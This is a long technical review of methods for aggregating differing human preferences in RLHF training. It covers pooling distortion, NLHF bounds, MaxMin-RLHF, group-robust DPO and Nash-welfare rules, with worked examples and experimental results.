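They give a new description of the problem with pooling, which is that it gives less weight to the people who are surest of what they want. This holds when reward is a weighted sum of a response's features and the feature differences between responses follow a bell curve. The pooled estimate is then a weighted mean of individual preferences. A person's weight is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the pairs, where $p$ is the probability that they pick the first response. Someone who picks each response half the time on a pair contributes 0.25, while someone who picks one of them 99 percent of the time contributes about 0.01.

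The sign estimator assumes that people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average, so for each person who values a response well above the average, another values it equally far below. The deviations then cancel, and the response with the higher average reward also wins more than half the comparisons. The reward model therefore only has to predict which response in each pair wins the majority, without matching the exact win rates, which the bend in the curve has distorted. In practice, Aouad and colleagues replace the usual loss with a smooth approximation to counting mistakes and leave the rest of the training pipeline unchanged.

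Aouad and colleagues tested this on 200 simulated people from an existing collection of more than 2,500 "digital twins", each consisting of a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini played each person and gave the probability that that person would prefer one response to another, on 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a preference vector to each simulated person and treated the average of those vectors as the truth. With 200,000 training comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average vectors was about 63 degrees for pooling and 41 for the sign estimator, where 0 is perfect and 90 means no relation. The rate of disagreement with the true average about which response was better was roughly 13 percent for pooling and under 8 percent for the sign estimator.

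The sign estimator also beat Chakraborty and colleagues' method, which sorts annotators into clusters and fits a reward to each cluster. Two clusters did better than plain pooling, but three or five did worse than two. In Aouad and colleagues' setup, each sampled user judged only five pairs, which is little information for clustering people. Community Alignment has many more comparisons per person, so clustering might do better there.

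The simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, which suggests that the sign estimator can tolerate some asymmetry, but it can't tolerate the kind that started the dispute. With just two responses, it always chooses the same one as pooled training, the response that wins more than half the time. In the example with the mild majority, both choose the wrong response at a precision of 100. The sign estimator would also fail in a similar case that Aouad and colleagues use to motivate their work, in which 70 percent of people slightly prefer a response and 30 percent strongly dislike it. It has an advantage over pooled training when one model has to fit many pairs at once, because it stops the most confident people from losing influence over the shared fit.

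### How much welfare pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues work out how large distortion can get in the worst case, with rewards between 0 and 1 and the same choice precision for everyone. If each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1},$$

even with unlimited data. This is about 1.08 at a precision of 1, 2.5 at 5 and 5 at 10, and for large $\beta$ it is close to $\beta/2$.

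The formula is the ratio of two slopes of the choice curve: its steepest slope, which is $\beta/4$ at a difference of 0, and its average slope between differences of 0 and 1, which is $\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12$. It therefore measures how much the curve bends. Per unit of reward, a faint preference can move the comparisons up to that many times as much as a strong one. This is why the two averages differ by a factor of 4.6 in the population with the 32 percent minority, and the factor approaches 5 as the majority's preference gets fainter. If only one of many responses has devoted supporters but every comparison splits evenly, a method that uses only those splits can do no better than chance at identifying that response.

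Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit exactly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a compact version of the proof. For any two rewards $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, the bent curve lies below a straight-line expression:

$$\sigma(\beta(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u - \big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)\,v.$$

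Let $u$ be a person's reward from the NLHF policy and $v$ their reward from the policy with the highest average welfare. NLHF finds a policy that no other policy beats on average, so the left side, averaged over people, is at least zero. The right side is therefore also at least zero, and rearranging shows that the best average welfare exceeds NLHF's by at most the ratio of the two slopes. The argument holds for any limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point.

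Pooled RLHF does worse, and Gölz and colleagues treat DPO as equivalent to it. With no limit on how far the policy moves, pooled RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the optimal factor. That square is 1.17 at a precision $\beta$ of 1 and 25 at a precision of 10. For large $\beta$, the distortion reaches about $\beta$ in some populations, which is twice the optimum. Pooling is therefore nearly as good as any other method when choices are very noisy, meaning $\beta$ is low.

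But a precision of 1 means choices are so noisy that someone who finds one response perfect and the other worthless would still pick the worthless one 27 percent of the time. At a precision of 5 this happens less than 1 percent of the time, which seems closer to how people choose when the difference is stark, but the guarantees are much weaker at that precision. The guarantees are also pessimistic. In the example with the mild majority, pooling picked the right response up to a precision of about 32.

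The most damaging result is that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when the policy has to stay near its starting point, as it does in practice. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, illustrated here with specific numbers. Suppose the precision is 10. Nearly everyone values response C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but two people in ten thousand value B at 1 and the others at 0. The starting model almost never writes C and can't learn to write it often while staying close to its starting point, so the choice is effectively between A and B. A's average value is about 0.1, and B's is 0.0002.

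Suppose, however, that C appears in the preference data 100,000 times as often as A or B. The reward model then learns about A and B almost entirely from comparisons with C. Both almost always lose to C, but B's two devoted supporters give it slightly more wins than A. RLHF therefore moves the policy to B, whose average value is 1/500 of A's. NLHF avoids this because it compares the reachable policies with each other.

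### The reply: which responses did people compare?

The exponential loss occurs only when the preference data consist almost entirely of a response that the starting model hardly ever writes. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch, rather than RLHF itself, causes the loss. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both the original analysis and the reply.

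Oko and colleagues instead analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme values of the fitted reward before training the policy. They also measure the mismatch differently, using $B$, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the preference data and its probability under the starting policy. In what they call a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion is of order $\beta B$, ignoring constants and slower-growing factors. Because $B$ is a logarithm, a hundredfold mismatch gives a $B$ of about 4.6, and a ten-thousandfold mismatch only doubles it.

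If the preference data come from the starting policy, the distortion is of order $\beta$, which is the best order any method can guarantee. Brodkey and colleagues state that this requires a precision of at least 1, unlimited comparisons, and two candidates drawn independently from the starting policy, and that it matches NLHF's factor only in growth rate. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes in its plain-language summary that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users differ, and that the loss under a mismatch is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

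The reply restores much of the case for pooling, at least for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's responses and train that model on them. It supports pooling less for those who train on PRISM or Community Alignment, where many of the responses came from other models or from a prompt for diverse values. Neither side's theorems show how much welfare pooling loses on a typical population. Estimating that loss requires measurements on people, such as those Wojtowicz and colleagues made with Community Alignment.

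Brodkey and colleagues ran a small check using real ratings of coffee rather than chatbot responses. The data came from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which thousands of people rated the same four coffees. They simulated one comparison for each of 3,369 participants from that person's ratings, trained on the comparisons, and measured welfare with held-out ratings. Each simulated choice followed the person's ratings without error. In that limit the worst-case factor is infinite, so the theory provides no guarantee.

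The actual losses were small. Distortion compares a group's welfare with what the best single mix of coffees for that group would bring. It was measured in six overlapping groups, including everyone together and groups by age, gender and coffee expertise. In the worst-served group, it averaged 1.28 for NLHF and 1.08 for a method that could serve different mixes to different groups. Serving all four coffees equally often, with no training, gave 1.12. NLHF and the other method that trained a single mix for everyone both raised average welfare above that untrained baseline but lowered welfare for several of the groups.

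## Protecting the group that does worst: max-min training

A shared model can raise average welfare while making some groups worse off, as the coffee ratings showed. People who favour max-min training think a developer should first consider how the model treats the people it treats worst, and that further gains for people it already serves well can't make up for treating others badly.

Chakraborty and colleagues take this egalitarian principle from the economist Amartya Sen's work on social choice. Machine-learning researchers had already applied the same idea to prediction errors. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) calls minimising the worst-off group's loss the "Rawlsian criterion", after the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own position in it. He argued that they would look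 first at the worst position. Someone who doesn't know whether a chatbot's developers will count them in the majority or in a small minority might likewise want training to protect the group that does worst.

Chakraborty and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about pooling. Suppose that 10 percent of annotators pick the shorter of two responses 90 percent of the time, and the other 90 percent pick it 30 percent of the time. In the pooled data, the shorter response wins 36 percent of comparisons, which is 6 percentage points from the majority's rate and 54 from the minority's. With two groups, the distance between a group's rate and the pooled rate equals the other group's share multiplied by the difference between the groups' rates. Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on how much less reward a group gets than it would from a model trained for it alone. The bound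 rises as the group gets smaller and as its preferences become more distinctive.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for single-reward training. It is an argument against pooling, but it doesn't show that max-min is better than averaging. Fitting a separate reward to each group avoids mixing their preferences, and a developer could then average those rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues choose to maximize the minimum for egalitarian reasons, so someone can accept the theorem and still reject max-min.

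### How MaxMin-RLHF works

Preference data often don't record which group an annotator belongs to, and recorded traits such as age may not match people's preferences. MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, therefore starts by sorting annotators into clusters with a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for finding hidden groups. The developer chooses the number of clusters and starts with one reward model for each. The procedure then alternates between two steps:

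1. Assign each annotator to the cluster whose reward model gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices taken together.
2. Refit each cluster's reward model to the choices of the annotators now assigned to it.

The clustering ends when the assignments stop changing. If one reward model gives each of an annotator's ten choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each a probability of 0.5, the whole record is about 29 times as likely under the first model as under the second. With a single choice the ratio would be only 1.4, so clustering needs several choices from each person.

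The second stage trains the policy. At each step, the algorithm estimates every cluster's expected reward under the current policy and finds the lowest. It then updates the policy to raise that cluster's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a different cluster then has the lowest reward, the next update targets that one. If the same cluster stays lowest throughout, every update targets it.

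The max-min algorithm has to compare rewards between clusters, but rewards fitted to preference comparisons have no fixed zero. Subtracting 1 from every score that one reward model gives could make its cluster the lowest and redirect the training. The reward models need a common scale before the algorithm can identify which cluster is worst off.

### What the simulated tests found

In their small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. They simulated a majority of 80 percent that preferred positive reviews, as judged by a sentiment classifier, and a minority of 20 percent that preferred short ones. The pooled model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while the max-min model wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case for max-min, because a short, positive review satisfies both groups.

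The larger experiment trained Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and used GPT-4 in place of human annotators. For each of three pairs of groups, Chakraborty and colleagues simulated 40 users per group and held out 10 of them for testing. The clustering put every user in the right group after four rounds.

Pooled reward models predicted minority groups' choices poorly. When the two groups in the first pair supplied equal amounts of data, the pooled model predicted 66.8 percent of one group's choices and 70.4 percent of the other's. At a ratio of two to one, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 48.8 percent, slightly below chance, and at ten to one it was 42 percent.

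The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained model's answer to the original Tulu2-7B's. The first number in each cell is for the group that was the majority in the unequal mixes, and the second is for the other group.

| Pair of simulated groups | Max-min | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
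| Second | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Max-min raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points in every pair compared with pooling at a ten-to-one ratio, and it did not lower the majority's. However, Chakraborty and colleagues describe an even split of users for the clustering and report only one max-min result per pair, so pooling on equal groups is the fairer comparison. Against that baseline, the second group gained only 2 to 8 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so the smaller of these differences could easily be due to chance.

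### Reweighting groups without a reward model

Ramesh and colleagues apply max-min to direct preference optimisation (DPO). Their method, group-robust preference optimisation, needs to know each annotator's group. It solves

$$\min_\pi \; \max_{\alpha} \; \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\pi),$$

where $L_g$ is the DPO loss on group $g$'s comparisons and the weights $\alpha_g$ add up to 1. For a fixed policy, the inner maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the formula amounts to minimising the worst group's loss.

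In practice the weights shift gradually. After each batch, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by an exponential function of its loss, rescales the weights and updates the policy with the new weights. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.5. In a simplified version with a step size of 0.5, the first group's weight rises to 55 percent after one round and would reach 88 percent after ten if the losses didn't change. The algorithm also corrects for the amount of data per group, so a group that supplies few comparisons doesn't lose influence.

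This method minimizes the worst group's loss, which measures how badly the policy predicts that group's choices. MaxMin-RLHF instead maximizes the worst group's welfare, which is the reward the group gets from the policy's responses. In one of their simulations, Ramesh and colleagues found that a group-robust method lowered the worst group's loss on held-out data, but its top-ranked response gave the worst group a lower true reward than the ordinary method's did. They attribute this to overfitting.

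In the simulations, a simpler method, weighting each comparison inversely to its group's size, did nearly as well as the robust method when groups differed only in how much data they supplied. The robust method's advantage was larger when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the robust method offers little benefit when groups are the same size and their preferences are equally hard to learn.

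### The test on five countries

Ramesh and colleagues also tested the method on real people's survey answers from GlobalOpinionQA for Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They first trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, to give each country's most popular answer. They then compared ordinary and group-robust versions of identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO. IPO aims for a fixed lead of the winning response over the losing one, which discourages the model from putting nearly all its probability on an answer that won a single comparison.

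Averaged over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss for the worst group and put more of that group's answer pairs in the right order. It also narrowed the gap in loss between the best and worst groups. Ramesh and colleagues present these results only in charts, without exact figures.

The hardest groups were numbers 2 and 5, which Ramesh and colleagues don't name. If the numbering follows the order in which they list the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. In that case, a shortage of data would not explain the difficulty, because Japan supplied the most data of the five and Egypt supplied nearly as much as Nigeria. Both groups were already behind before the preference training began, and Ramesh and colleagues trace the problem to the underlying model. The robust version therefore gave these two groups more weight.

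The experiment provides little evidence about a shared policy, because the prompt names the country and the model can answer differently for each country. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the robust and ordinary versions of the reward objective have the same optimal policy in this case. The weights still matter because one network of limited size has to learn all five sets of answers. The test therefore shows only that reweighting can spread a model's learning more evenly across countries.

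### Two rules called "min"

Researchers use "min" for two rules that can choose different policies. The max-min objective takes each group's average reward over all prompts and then finds the lowest average:

$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}[\,r_g(x,y)\,].$$

The other rule finds the lowest group reward for each response, then averages these minimums:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\min_g r_g(x,y)\big].$$

Suppose there are two prompts and two groups. Policy P pleases one group on each prompt, while policy Q gives both groups a mediocre answer on each prompt.

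| | Group 1, prompt 1 | Group 1, prompt 2 | Group 2, prompt 1 | Group 2, prompt 2 | Minimum of group averages | Average of response minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0.5** | 0 |
| Policy Q | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | **0.3** |

P scores higher when we take the minimum of the group averages, because each group's good answer makes up for its bad one. If we instead take the minimum for each response, Q scores higher, because every response from P gives one group nothing. The response-by-response score can never be higher than the minimum of the group averages, because it doesn't let a group's good result on one prompt make up for a bad result on another.

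The choice of rule depends on how much harm a bad answer does. If the prompts are about holiday plans, a group can reasonably accept a poor answer to one in exchange for an excellent answer to another. But if a response insults a group's religion, a good answer to another question doesn't repair the harm, so the stricter rule looks more attractive. Its drawback is that it makes responses bland, because each one has to be tolerable to every group.

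The response-by-response rule is easier to implement because a developer can take the lowest group reward for each response as a single score and run ordinary reinforcement learning on it. MaxMin-RLHF uses the minimum of group averages, but it can behave more like the stricter response-by-response rule if it estimates the averages from too few prompts. In the example, if each update draws two prompts at random, half of the draws contain the same prompt twice, and P's lowest group average is 0 on those. P's expected score is then 0.25, below Q's 0.3. With four prompts per update, P's expected score is 0.31, which is higher than Q's. Results for "min" aggregation, including those on opinion surveys, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers took the minimum for each response or across group averages.

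### Estimating a small group's reward

Max-min training relies most heavily on the reward of the worst-off group. If that group is small, its reward is also the least accurately estimated. Other things being equal, the error in a fitted reward shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a group that supplies 1 percent of the data has an error about ten times as large as the full dataset would give. Training may then fit the policy to errors in the estimated reward rather than to preferences anyone holds.

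*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. Max-min training served smaller minorities worse, and the minority did roughly as well as the majority only when it supplied at least about 20 percent of the data.

In ordinary MaxMin-RLHF, each group's reward model learns its own weight for every feature that the language model computes. As a remedy, Mukherjee and colleagues add a shared layer that condenses these features into a few traits, and they train it on all groups' comparisons. Each group then needs only its own weights on those traits. A minority's few comparisons are needed only to estimate how much the group values traits such as concision or correctness, because the model can learn to recognize the traits from everyone's data.

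They tested this on three tasks: film reviews, school mathematics problems and single-turn dialogue, in which the model gives one reply. For the film reviews, they simulated a majority that wanted short reviews and a minority that wanted positive, fairly short ones. For the mathematics problems, the simulated majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations, while both gave some weight to correctness. For these two tasks, the table shows how often the minority preferred each method's answer to that of a max-min model trained on the true rewards. This is a demanding comparison, so win rates below 50 percent are expected.

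| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews, separate rewards | Film reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, separate rewards | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

In the table, the shared version's largest gain over separate rewards, about 20 percentage points, came in mathematics with a 5 percent minority. At 15 and 20 percent, it did worse than separate rewards. A plausible explanation is that borrowing from the majority helps when a group has little data but distorts its reward once it has enough. Part of the 20-point gain may come from an unlucky training run, though. In mathematics, separate rewards did much worse with a 5 percent minority than with a 1 percent minority, which a shortage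 of data can't explain.

The film-review and mathematics tasks also suit the method because Mukherjee and colleagues gave the simulated groups a common preference. Real groups probably share some preferences too, such as preferring accurate answers. Sharing helps a minority more if the traits learned mostly from other people include those that make the minority distinctive.

### Can one group dictate the outcome?

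Max-min ignores both the size of the worst-off group and how much everyone else loses. In an invented example, one response is worth 0.90 to 99 percent of people and 0.20 to the remaining 1 percent, and another is worth 0.25 and 0.21 to the same two groups. Max-min selects the second, which is worth 0.65 less to the 99 percent and only 0.01 more to the 1 percent.

Defenders of max-min can accept this in principle and point out that such cases need an unusual combination of rewards. They can also soften the rule. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the strict version may be too conservative and may lower average performance, and they propose mixing it with the average:

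$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\pi) + \chi \max_g L_g(\pi).$$

Here the developer chooses the group weights $\mu_g$, and $\chi$ runs from 0 for the average to 1 for the strict rule. If we apply the same mixture to rewards in the example, with weights that match the population, the second response wins only when $\chi$ is above 0.98. So a modest weight on the average is enough to rule out the most extreme sacrifices, but Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to choose $\chi$. Another option is to guarantee each person a minimum level of welfare and maximise the average above it.

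Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, argue that reweighting tends to raise accuracy for a minority by lowering it for the majority. They look instead for changes that help some groups and harm none, which economists call Pareto improvements. Their method trains a specialist reward model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce each specialist's judgements on that group's comparisons. The single model takes a user's identity and past choices as input but doesn't need a group label when in use.

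The tests used two datasets with simulated preferences. On DSP, an ordinary pooled reward model predicted 31.5 percent of minority choices and 78.8 percent of majority choices. Reweighting predicted 72.7 and 76.4 percent, and the paper's proposed method predicted 74.5 and 78.7 percent. On PersonalLLM, reweighting scored higher than the pooled model for both groups, so it doesn't always reduce accuracy for the majority. These figures measure how well a personalised reward model predicts choices. The groups' preferences still conflict when one policy has to give everybody the same response.

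Brodkey and colleagues avoid that conflict by letting the policy depend on the user's groups. Suppose two equally common types of people want opposite responses, and each response is worth 1 to the type that wants it and 0 to the other. Any single mix of responses used for everyone gives an average of 0.5, but a policy that is given each person's type can give everyone 1. Training a separate model for each group would achieve this if groups never overlapped. But a user can belong to several groups and still receives only one response, and training a model for every combination of groups would leave very little data for each.

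Their algorithm keeps a mix of responses for each group, combines the mixes for a user's groups, and then updates them from that user's comparison. It aims to ensure that no fixed mix of responses would beat the policy by much in comparisons within any group. This is more demanding than raising the minimum, because it also protects groups that aren't worst off. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population, so protecting small groups still takes a lot of data. The system must also know a user's groups whenever it answers, which some developers and users may not want.

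### Noise that looks like neglect

A group can have a high loss because its members choose inconsistently or because their choices were recorded badly. More training won't fix either problem, but max-min training will keep focusing on that group as long as its loss is the highest.

*Focus on the Common Good* (2021) uses a simulated classification task to show how max-min training can fail to protect a small group. Two groups had 450 examples each and a third had 100. The researchers flipped 20 percent of the labels in one of the large groups, then applied group distributionally robust optimisation, the general technique behind the method of Ramesh and colleagues. This trained the model only on the group with the flipped labels, so the small group, whose labels were clean, got no help.

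One alternative to comparing groups by loss is to compare them by regret, which is a group's loss minus the lowest loss any model could achieve for it. Suppose the members of one group choose at random between two responses, so even a perfect model has a loss of 0.693 on their choices. In another group, members pick the better response 90 percent of the time, so a perfect model has a loss of 0.325. If the current losses are 0.70 and 0.45, training on the group with the highest loss means training on the first group, whose loss can fall by at most 0.007. Training on the group with the highest regret means training on the second, whose loss can fall by up to 0.125.

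*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) tested a regret method on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs. The method did better than the highest-loss rule when some groups had noisier labels than others, but slightly worse than both comparison methods without the added noise. Regret also requires an estimate of each group's lowest achievable loss. For a small group, that estimate depends on the same few comparisons that made the group's reward hard to learn.

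MaxMin-RLHF compares rewards instead of losses, but noise can distort this comparison too. The less consistently a group chooses, the less its fitted rewards vary between responses. A group with very inconsistent choices therefore gains little measured reward from any policy and may have the lowest reward throughout training. Mukherjee and colleagues give a theorem with a similar implication, that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy would spread its probability most widely over responses. This can't hold for arbitrary reward models, because adding a constant to a group's rewards can change its rank without changing its ideal policy. If the groups' rewards share a zero point and the theorem applies, max-min training may prioritize the group that cares least about the outcome.

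### Measuring the worst group

Even in a careful experiment, researchers can misjudge how much the worst group gained. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) studied this problem in prompt optimisation, where software rewrites a model's instructions to improve its answers. They used classification tasks, such as spotting toxic comments, and did no preference training, but the same statistical problem arises whenever researchers try many versions of a system and report the best result for the lowest-scoring group.

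Test scores vary by chance, so the best of many versions will usually look better than the starting point even if none is. On comments that mentioned eight different identities, the best of 36 prompts raised the worst group's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Marchenko and Somov calculated that chance alone would produce an average gain of 2.7 points. On all three of their benchmarks, the gain expected from chance was about three times as large for the worst group as for the whole test set.

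The same measure can also hide a real improvement. In a test with six languages, the model was initially least accurate on Amharic, and one prompt raised its accuracy there by 6.1 points. Accuracy on German fell slightly, by an amount that chance could explain, and became the lowest of the six. The reported worst-group gain was therefore only 2.4 points and not statistically significant. Marchenko and Somov recommend also reporting the gain for the group that was worst at the start, which is never smaller than the worst-group gain.

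For the test on five countries, Ramesh and colleagues held out 10 percent of each country's data, which comes to about 31 questions for China and 71 for Japan. An accuracy measured on 31 questions can have a margin of error of nearly 18 percentage points. Running the training five times evens out some of its randomness, but it doesn't add questions if the test set stays the same.

Dividing people into more groups makes the measurement harder still. Marchenko and Somov randomly divided one set of test examples and predictions into ten groups. Before the division, 17 of 22 optimised prompts had shown a significant gain, but afterwards none showed a significant gain in the lowest group score. A developer who divides annotators more finely to find neglected people therefore needs a larger test set to tell whether the training helped them.

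## Between the average and the minimum: Nash welfare and related rules

Max-min training can greatly reduce most people's reward for the sake of a tiny gain to the worst-off group, while averaging can leave that group with almost nothing. Compromise rules give extra weight to gains for groups that have little, but still count every group's reward.

### How much a compromise rule will trade

Without the KL penalty, the policy that maximizes Nash welfare also maximizes $\sum_g w_g \log V_g(\pi)$, because logarithms turn a product into a sum. A small gain $\varepsilon$ for group $g$ adds about $w_g\,\varepsilon / V_g$ to this sum, so it counts nine times as much for a group with $V_g = 0.1$ as for an equally weighted group with $V_g = 0.9$.

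Suppose a change to the model raises the worse served of these two groups from 0.10 to 0.15. The average-reward objective favours the change only if the better served group loses less than 0.05. Under Nash welfare the better served group can lose up to 0.30, and under max-min up to 0.75.

The limit matters most when a group is very small. Suppose one response is worth 0.90 to 99 percent of people and 0.20 to the other 1 percent, while a second is worth 0.25 and 0.21. Max-min selects the second response. Nash welfare selects the first, whether the groups are weighted by population or equally.

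How well Nash welfare protects the 1 percent depends on those weights. With equal weights, it would switch to the other response if the popular one were worth less than about 0.06 to the small group, instead of 0.20. With population weights, it would switch only if that value were practically zero. A developer who wants Nash welfare to protect very small groups therefore has to give them more weight than their share of the population.

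### Estimating a reward for each party

Zhong and colleagues developed a version of Nash welfare for training on comparisons, which they motivate with a simple case. Half the population values responses A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. The pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair, so pooled training doesn't favor the compromise, B. Averaging separately estimated rewards doesn't favor B either, because all three responses average 0.5. Nash welfare favors B because it scores B at 0.5 and the other two at 0.

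The example assumes that the model always gives the same response to a prompt. If it could give A half the time and C the rest, both halves of the population would also average 0.5, and Nash welfare would rate this mixture as highly as B.

The method requires data that record which party made each comparison, where a party can be a person or a group. It has three steps:

1. Estimate a reward for each party as a weighted sum of a few traits. All parties' comparisons help to identify the traits, much as in the shared-trait version of max-min training, but each party has its own weights.
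2. For each party, work out the range of rewards that its comparisons leave plausible.
3. Score every policy by its Nash welfare under the least favourable rewards in those ranges, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The last step makes the method pessimistic. Suppose a party's data suggest that one policy is worth between 0.20 and 0.80 to that party, and another between 0.45 and 0.55. Both ranges have a midpoint of 0.50, but the method uses their lower ends, 0.20 and 0.45. This stops it from choosing a policy that looks good only because the dataset has few comparisons of similar responses.

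Zhong and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best achievable Nash welfare shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per party. They prove the same bound for the average-reward and max-min objectives, and conclude that the choice among the three is mainly about values, not how hard the rewards are to learn. When parties supply different amounts of data, the bound depends on the smallest number of comparisons from any party.

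They also argue that Nash welfare handles rewards on different scales better than a plain average does. Multiplying one party's rewards by five multiplies every policy's Nash welfare by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Only Nash welfare has this property within the family of rules they consider, although it still needs a zero point for each party.

Zhong and colleagues tested their Nash welfare method only in two small simulations, without a language model or data from real people. The main simulation had three prompts, nine possible responses and 24 invented parties in three clusters. In each run, half of the parties supplied n comparisons each and the other half supplied 2n each, with n ranging from 150 to 3,000 across runs. Throughout that range, the method came closer to the best Nash welfare than pooling did. Pooling still fell well short when every party had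 equal weight, so unequal amounts of data were not the only cause. The Nash policy also came closer than the pooled policy to the best average and the best minimum. The comparison didn't include policies trained for the average or the minimum, so it supports keeping track of who made each choice more than it supports Nash welfare in particular.

Zhong and colleagues cite an earlier study from 2022, in which Michiel Bakker and colleagues used the same family of rules to fine-tune language models towards consensus among people with different preferences.

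### Two families of rules

Nash welfare belongs to the family of power means, which has one adjustable parameter, $p$:

$$M_p(\pi) = \Big(\sum_g w_g\, V_g(\pi)^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

When $p = 1$, this is the average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes Nash welfare, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. Economists have shown that only this family satisfies six plausible requirements for a welfare measure, but those requirements don't determine $p$.

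Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose a different family, which takes the logarithm of an average of exponentials. With group weights added to their formula, it is

$$A_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\sum_g w_g\, e^{\alpha r_g}\Big).$$

The rule is defined as the average at $\alpha = 0$. Negative values of $\alpha$ move it towards the minimum group reward, and positive values towards the maximum.

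The table applies both families to the three responses from the worked example, with group weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent. Response A is worth 0.90, 0.40 and 0.05 to the three groups, B is worth 0.60, 0.60 and 0.30, and C is worth 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ($p = 1$ or $\alpha = 0$) | **0.665** | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Power mean, $p = 0$ (Nash welfare) | 0.529 | **0.560** | 0.474 |
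| Power mean, $p = -1$ | 0.293 | **0.545** | 0.472 |
| Power mean, $p = -5$ | 0.079 | 0.452 | **0.467** |
| Log-mean-exponential, $\alpha = -1$ | **0.616** | 0.566 | 0.474 |
| Log-mean-exponential, $\alpha = -5$ | 0.416 | **0.540** | 0.472 |
| Log-mean-exponential, $\alpha = -20$ | 0.165 | 0.414 | **0.462** |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.30 | **0.40** |

In both families, the choice changes from A to B to C as the parameter falls. The changes occur at $p \approx 0.18$ and $p \approx -4.4$ for power means, and at $\alpha \approx -2$ and $\alpha \approx -12.7$ for the log-mean-exponential rule.

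Adding the same amount to every group's reward can change the ranking under a power mean, but multiplying every reward by the same positive number cannot. The reverse is true of the log-mean-exponential rule, so the effect of its $\alpha$ depends on the reward scale. An $\alpha$ of −1 is close to averaging if rewards run from 0 to 1, but on ratings from 1 to 100, such as PRISM's, it would be a hundred times as strong and behave much more like max-min. A developer who copies $\alpha$ from another experiment therefore also has to copy the reward scale.

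Park and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$, from minus infinity to plus infinity, on text summarisation. They give only sample summaries for this experiment, so readers can't tell how much any group gained or lost.

Compromise rules also take more computation to train than averages. If a developer already has the best policy for each group, all with the same KL penalty, they can get the best policy for the average by multiplying the groups' response probabilities together, with the weights as exponents, and rescaling. They can then try new weights without more training. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, point out that this shortcut fails for any $p$ below 1.

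Their solution replaces the compromise rule with a series of weighted averages. The developer sets a target score, and the algorithm finds the combination of group rewards that reaches it and is closest to the current rewards. It then weights each group in proportion to its shortfall from that combination, maximises the weighted average, and repeats. For example, if the rule is max-min, the target is 0.5 and the groups are at 0.90, 0.40 and 0.05, the shortfalls are 0, 0.10 and 0.45. The next average therefore puts 82 percent of the weight on the worst-off group and 18 percent on the middle one. Because each step only maximises a weighted average, the developer can reuse the groups' existing policies.

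### Replacing rewards with rankings

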